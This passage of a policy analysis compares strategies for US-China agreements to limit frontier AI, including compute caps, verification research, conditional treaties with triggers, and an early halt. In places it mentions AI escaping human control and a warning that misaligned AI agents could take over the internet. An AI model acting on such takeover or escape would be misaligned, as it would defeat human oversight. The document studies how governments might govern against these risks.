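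Four famous cases may make crowding out look more common than it is, because prominent failures attract people looking for someone to blame, while campaigns in which large and small agreements advanced together get less attention. But modest proposals that officials dropped before any formal talks could leave few records, which would make crowding out look less common than it is.

AI also differs from the earlier technologies in ways that make a strict agreement harder to reach, whether or not a modest one competes with it. Governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, will probably keep advancing it whatever governments do. People had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city, but many of the risks of AI are harder to picture. Additional nuclear weapons add less to a country's security once it can reliably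 retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful.

The successful agreements also had the advantage of restricting things that had substitutes. Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and the nuclear powers could move their tests underground. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. A strict compute cap would require them to do that. If the cap failed, the lack of a substitute would be a more likely cause than the time diplomats had spent negotiating a hotline.

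In some ways, though, a compute cap resembles arms control more than climate policy. Prins and Rayner explain that nuclear arms reductions were relatively simple because they involved two countries and a single technology under direct government control, and did not obviously conflict with economic goals. Two countries also hold most of the world's AI computing power, and inspectors can count chips. A cap wouldn't need consensus among 168 governments, so it could avoid one of Kyoto's main problems. But companies own most of the chips, and limiting the use of those chips would conflict with economic goals much more than dismantling warheads did.

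Delay could also do more harm with AI than it did with nuclear testing. The world survived the 33 years between the two test bans partly because the superpowers already had enough weapons to deter each other, and each new test changed rather little. If AI companies automate their own research within a few years, as some of their leaders expect, even a five-year delay could mean that a strict agreement comes after the models it was meant to prevent have been built.

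## Whether to begin with small agreements or seek strict limits at once

The harm from delay depends on how soon the world needs strict limits, and people who disagree about that recommend different first steps. Their proposals follow four strategies, each with its own assumptions.

| Strategy | Time | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build up from modest exchange | Years remain | Grows through regular contact | Misuse and failures that experts can treat as technical problems |
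| Prepare now, decide later | Enough to develop tools and to get a warning | Scarce, so technology has to replace some of it | Possibly severe, but uncertain |
| Agree now on a trigger | Enough to act between the warning and the harm | Enough to accept a rival's test results | Severe, but measurable in time |
| Seek a halt as soon as possible | Short | Low, but shared fear can make up for it | Possibly human extinction, with no reliable warning |

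### Building up from modest exchange

Brookings set out the least demanding strategy in July 2026, between the Beijing and Washington summits. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. The first risks they covered would be cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure.

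Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment describes "parallel" action, in which the United States and China would each adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure worthwhile, without bargaining and whatever the other did. The model for this is the 2024 statement on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, Biden and Xi negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, since each already thought the policy wise.

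Parallel action is easy to agree on because it requires nothing that a government wouldn't do alone, but this also limits what it can achieve. In the earlier payoff example, across a wide middle range of fear, a deal could hold but neither country would limit itself alone. Exchanging test results wouldn't change that unless the results made at least one of them much more afraid.

The Brookings dialogue isn't designed to lead to a strict agreement either. Brookings would leave red lines for later, and advises against aiming for a binding treaty or even shared norms. But Chris McGuire wants the talks to aim for some constraints on China's AI and modest ones on American AI. Anyone who favours small steps because they might lead to a cap would have to add a goal like McGuire's.

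### Preparing now and deciding later

The Institute for Progress leaves open whether to set limits but wants governments to be able to decide later. It estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. It mainly proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to fund this work, provide hardware for experiments and build a data centre whose use outsiders can check. Hardware is a serious bottleneck because one rack of the latest AI servers can cost more than $3 million.

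The consortium would also run a contest. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign mock agreements with the others about how they would use their chips. Teams could win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The Institute admits that a hostile government would try harder than any contestant, but the contest could still expose weak verification methods before a treaty depended on them.

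In the dialogue with China, American officials would work on common guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification methods to use, and whether the two countries or a third party should run the checks. The ten members of an international network of AI institutes would do similar work and involve countries outside the network, such as China. American intelligence agencies would improve their own monitoring of foreign data centres, in case governments need a deal before verification technology is ready. Without it, the Institute expects a deal to require large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns, so an agreement to pace AI might in practice be a pause.

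The case for preparing rests on option value, the worth of keeping a choice open. Take the invented compute cap from earlier, worth 220 if the risks prove serious and −20 if they prove small, with even odds. Suppose governments wait to find out. If the risks prove serious, they have a 10 per cent chance of getting a working cap without preparation and a 40 per cent chance with it. Preparation then adds

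$$0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.1) \times 220 = 33$$

If preparation costs 5, it is well worth doing. Its expected benefit would still cover that cost if the chance of serious risks were only 8 per cent.

Waiting is a separate choice from preparing, and it is worth much less. If governments could sign a working cap today, its expected value would be $0.5 \times 220 - 0.5 \times 20 = 100$. Waiting for proof of danger before signing would be worth 110, because it avoids an unnecessary cap, but that advantage disappears if the chance of the proof coming too late is more than 9 per cent. Because the gain from a needed cap is so much larger than the loss from an unnecessary one, option value is only a weak reason to delay negotiating, though it is a strong reason to build verification tools.

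Preparation can also reduce trust. The Institute would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to lengthen the American lead, and Chinese officials already associate chip tracking with American export controls. The Institute acknowledges that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the verification tools less, but it thinks speed probably matters more than their support. This judgment seems doubtful for tools that China would have to accept.

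### Agreeing now on what will trigger restraint

A *conditional treaty* commits governments now to restraint that begins only if something specific happens. In 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* suggested that the United States, China and others agree to halt potentially unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, turned this idea into a procedure:

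1. A model comes under the treaty if its training uses more than a set amount of compute.
2. Public AI safety institutes test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Auditors also check the company's security and risk management.
3. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the government concerned makes sure that the company pauses development.

Compute determines only which models the institutes examine, but experts still disagree about where to set the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals ranging from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ FLOP, and would let the institutes choose the threshold.

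Governments might sign a conditional treaty more readily than a cap because they don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is. A government that thinks the risks are exaggerated can expect never to reach the trigger, and a government that takes them seriously gets a way to stop if the trigger is reached. The Institute for Progress similarly hopes that concrete thresholds would help people who disagree about the risks to compromise.

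The hard part is defining what would trigger a pause. In an online discussion of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a reader objected that it left the crucial details for institutes to work out later. A reply on behalf of the proposal conceded that others would have to decide when to pause.

Tests can't yet settle whether a model is safe. Rewording a test can change the result significantly, and Britain's AI institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be little help to someone making a weapon. Other researchers would require companies to prove that their models are safe. Since nobody can yet prove this, a strict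 version of the rule would immediately halt every frontier model.

The Institute for Progress gives some more concrete triggers, though only as illustrations:

- an AI system finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system;
- AI helps someone to design and make an effective biological weapon with less than a set investment in commercially available equipment;
- incidents involving misaligned AI cause more than a set amount of harm in a given period;
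- models improve faster than a set rate.

A working biological weapon would be hard to dispute, but a treaty that took effect only after one appeared might come too late. Governments could detect rapid improvement in AI earlier, but they would argue more about what it meant. A company or intelligence agency might keep secret that an encryption system had been broken.

The trigger also has to allow for delay. Suppose institutes test a model every three months and take two months to agree on the results, and governments then need another month to enforce a pause. Up to six months could pass between the model reaching the trigger and the halt. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, so they could grow by a factor of 2.3 in that time. Governments would therefore have to set the trigger at less than half the level they consider dangerous.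 A trigger that low would look premature to the sceptical governments that the treaty was meant to attract.

Each government would have to trust the other's tests, as it would under a protocol on non-state groups. The treaty would also leave enforcement to each government. The country in the lead would have the most to lose from a pause, and could dispute the test results to avoid one.

### Seeking a halt as soon as possible

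In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for a trigger before imposing a halt, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also expect chips to spread to more owners, and governments to build secret facilities as they recognise what superintelligence could do for them. Both changes would make a later halt harder to verify.

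But Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty lacks political support today, so an appendix describes how governments might reach it in six stages:

1. The United States and China jointly rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs.
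3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check compliance.
4. They put the full agreement into effect.
5. The world works on controlling superintelligence and on related problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. Governments apply the solutions and allow safe superintelligence.

The strategy with the strictest goal therefore begins with a declaration and a communication channel. Unlike in the Brookings proposal, the early stages also prepare for limits, for instance by producing lists of data centres that inspectors would later need. Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and they give no dates. It needn't lead to a single treaty. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, also from MIRI, anticipates that different treaties will cover different parts.

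Supporters of an early start also argue that negotiators don't need to know the detailed rules in advance. The online essay *What exactly would an international AI treaty say* claims that countries with clear, largely shared goals end up with strong treaties. According to the essay, governments called for a World Health Organization pandemic treaty in 2021 without agreeing on what it should achieve, and it ended up with hardly any real commitments. The nuclear powers, by contrast, agreed that they wanted to avoid nuclear war and worked out a long series of treaties as particular problems arose. A reader of the essay added that trade negotiators also start from a general aim, and that nobody can know what the United States or China would refuse until they bargain.

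This is a good answer to people who say talks must wait for the technical rules. But it assumes the United States and China share the goal, and they may not. Nobody expected to benefit from a nuclear war, but either government may still see superintelligence as a prize. The essay also concedes that the world was lucky that countries built nuclear weapons slowly for two decades, and AI developers are moving much faster.

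### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei drew on several of these strategies in the essay that China criticised in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
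2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verifying compliance seriously.

Amodei says the steps needn't come strictly in order. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. These evaluators fit the strategy of preparing now because they provide a kind of verification that needs no new hardware. They could also help a conditional treaty by noticing a trigger while a company is still training a model.

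The second step would slow companies in democracies before China had agreed to anything. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the third step as coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls. That is closer to the Brookings dialogue than to a halt in AI development, which he calls infeasible and undesirable.

Much of this plan may come too late for the danger that prompted it. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. Companies could admit evaluators in that time, but governments are unlikely to negotiate and test a global agreement. Amodei recognises that legislation is also slow, and in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he urges companies to set standards voluntarily while lawmakers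 work.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's reliance on a closed group of states because an engineered virus or an uncontrolled AI system would threaten members and non-members alike, and an arrangement that excludes much of the world would struggle to verify compliance or gain legitimacy. This objection is more persuasive against a permanent coalition than a temporary one, since American companies build the most capable models. But even under a temporary coalition, if democracies slowed down and kept their export controls, China would gain time to catch up but have no new reason to restrain itself.

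### Whether trust can grow as fast as AI

Small steps can lead to strict limits only if they produce enough trust before the limits are needed. So far they have been slow. Two years passed between the Geneva talks and the agreement to hold a new official dialogue, and the incident channel still isn't open. Progress was slow in the Cold War too, when the superpowers' first limits on strategic weapons came in 1972, nine years after the hotline.

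At the rate the Institute for Progress gives, AI's cyber capabilities would grow about 28-fold in two years. The trust required would also rise, because the more a secret training run could achieve, the surer each government has to be of catching one. Trust built only through regular meetings would almost certainly grow too slowly to keep up.

But trust between rivals doesn't grow steadily. Rivals became more willing to negotiate after the Cuban Missile Crisis and after the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos model. Trust can also fall quickly.

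Small steps may matter more for the groundwork they leave in place when leaders become frightened than for the goodwill they create. Scientists from both sides had already studied how to detect atmospheric tests before negotiators quickly finished the limited test ban in 1963. For AI, the equivalent would be inspection methods that both countries have tried, or a list of declared data centres. A joint trial of inspections is therefore a better early step than a general exchange of best practices, even if both create equal goodwill.

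### If strict limits are needed in two years or in ten

Some leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, which would leave about two years to agree on strict limits. The Institute for Progress also cites a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR, in which AI can do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. The Institute adds that full automation might only sustain the current rate of progress, so strict limits could become necessary later, or never.

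If governments had only two years left, they couldn't work through the stages one at a time. Even the much weaker Council of Europe convention took about that long to negotiate, and reliable checks on what data centres compute would probably not be ready. The United States and China would have to start negotiating limits now, while they counted chips and tested verification methods. They would probably have to accept a cruder limit on the largest sites, with resident inspectors and the power to switch chips off. Modest exchange alone would fail, and a conditional treaty would help only if governments could agree within months on what would trigger it.

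If ten years remain, a slower sequence makes more sense. Governments could spend the first five years improving verification and tests of models, then negotiate with better evidence about the danger. A strict cap on computing power signed now might work less well, because better algorithms would weaken it and political support could fade before the danger became serious. Tracking chips would still be urgent, since more chips spread to more owners every year.

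Nobody knows which deadline is right. The table gives invented chances that each order produces working limits in time.

| Order | Limits needed within two years | Limits needed within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Seek strict limits at once | 5% | 20% |
| Build up first | 1% | 40% |

If both successes are equally valuable, seeking strict limits at once is better only for someone at least 83 per cent sure of the two-year deadline. This threshold depends on the assumption that demanding limits early halves the chance of getting them later. If the demand lowered that chance only from 40 to 38 per cent, a one-in-three probability of the short deadline would be enough. If the demand did not lower it at all, seeking limits at once would never be worse.

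The best order therefore depends on how soon the danger comes and how much harm an early demand for strict limits would do. The events of September 2026 suggest that the harm may be small, though no government has yet made such a demand. Governments can also reduce the harm by asking for limits on both countries and continuing the modest talks if the answer is no.

### Steps that all four strategies share

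The disagreement about order leaves a good deal of common ground. The table compares the main proposal for each strategy.

| Step | Modest exchange | Prepare now | Conditional treaty | Early halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular contact between technical experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, through AI safety institutes | Yes |
| Shared work on testing models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Contact between meetings about urgent developments | Yes, under domestic law | Yes, by companies and the public | Yes, including hotlines |
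| Verification research | Not included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracking chips | Not included | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed trigger for restraint | Perhaps later | Guidelines without a commitment | Yes | No, limits apply from the start |
| Binding limits on AI development | No | Left open | If institutes find unacceptable risk | Yes |

All four proposals include expert contact, shared work on testing and some form of incident reporting, so governments can start on these without agreeing about the deadline. Only the Brookings proposal leaves out verification research, and American and Chinese experts could add it to their dialogue as another technical subject without starting to negotiate a limit. Chip tracking would be harder to add, because Brookings wants to keep export controls out of the talks and China distrusts the technology.

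Governments still have to decide when to discuss limits. They can leave the subject off the agenda for now if they have ten years, but if they have only two, they will probably run out of time by waiting.
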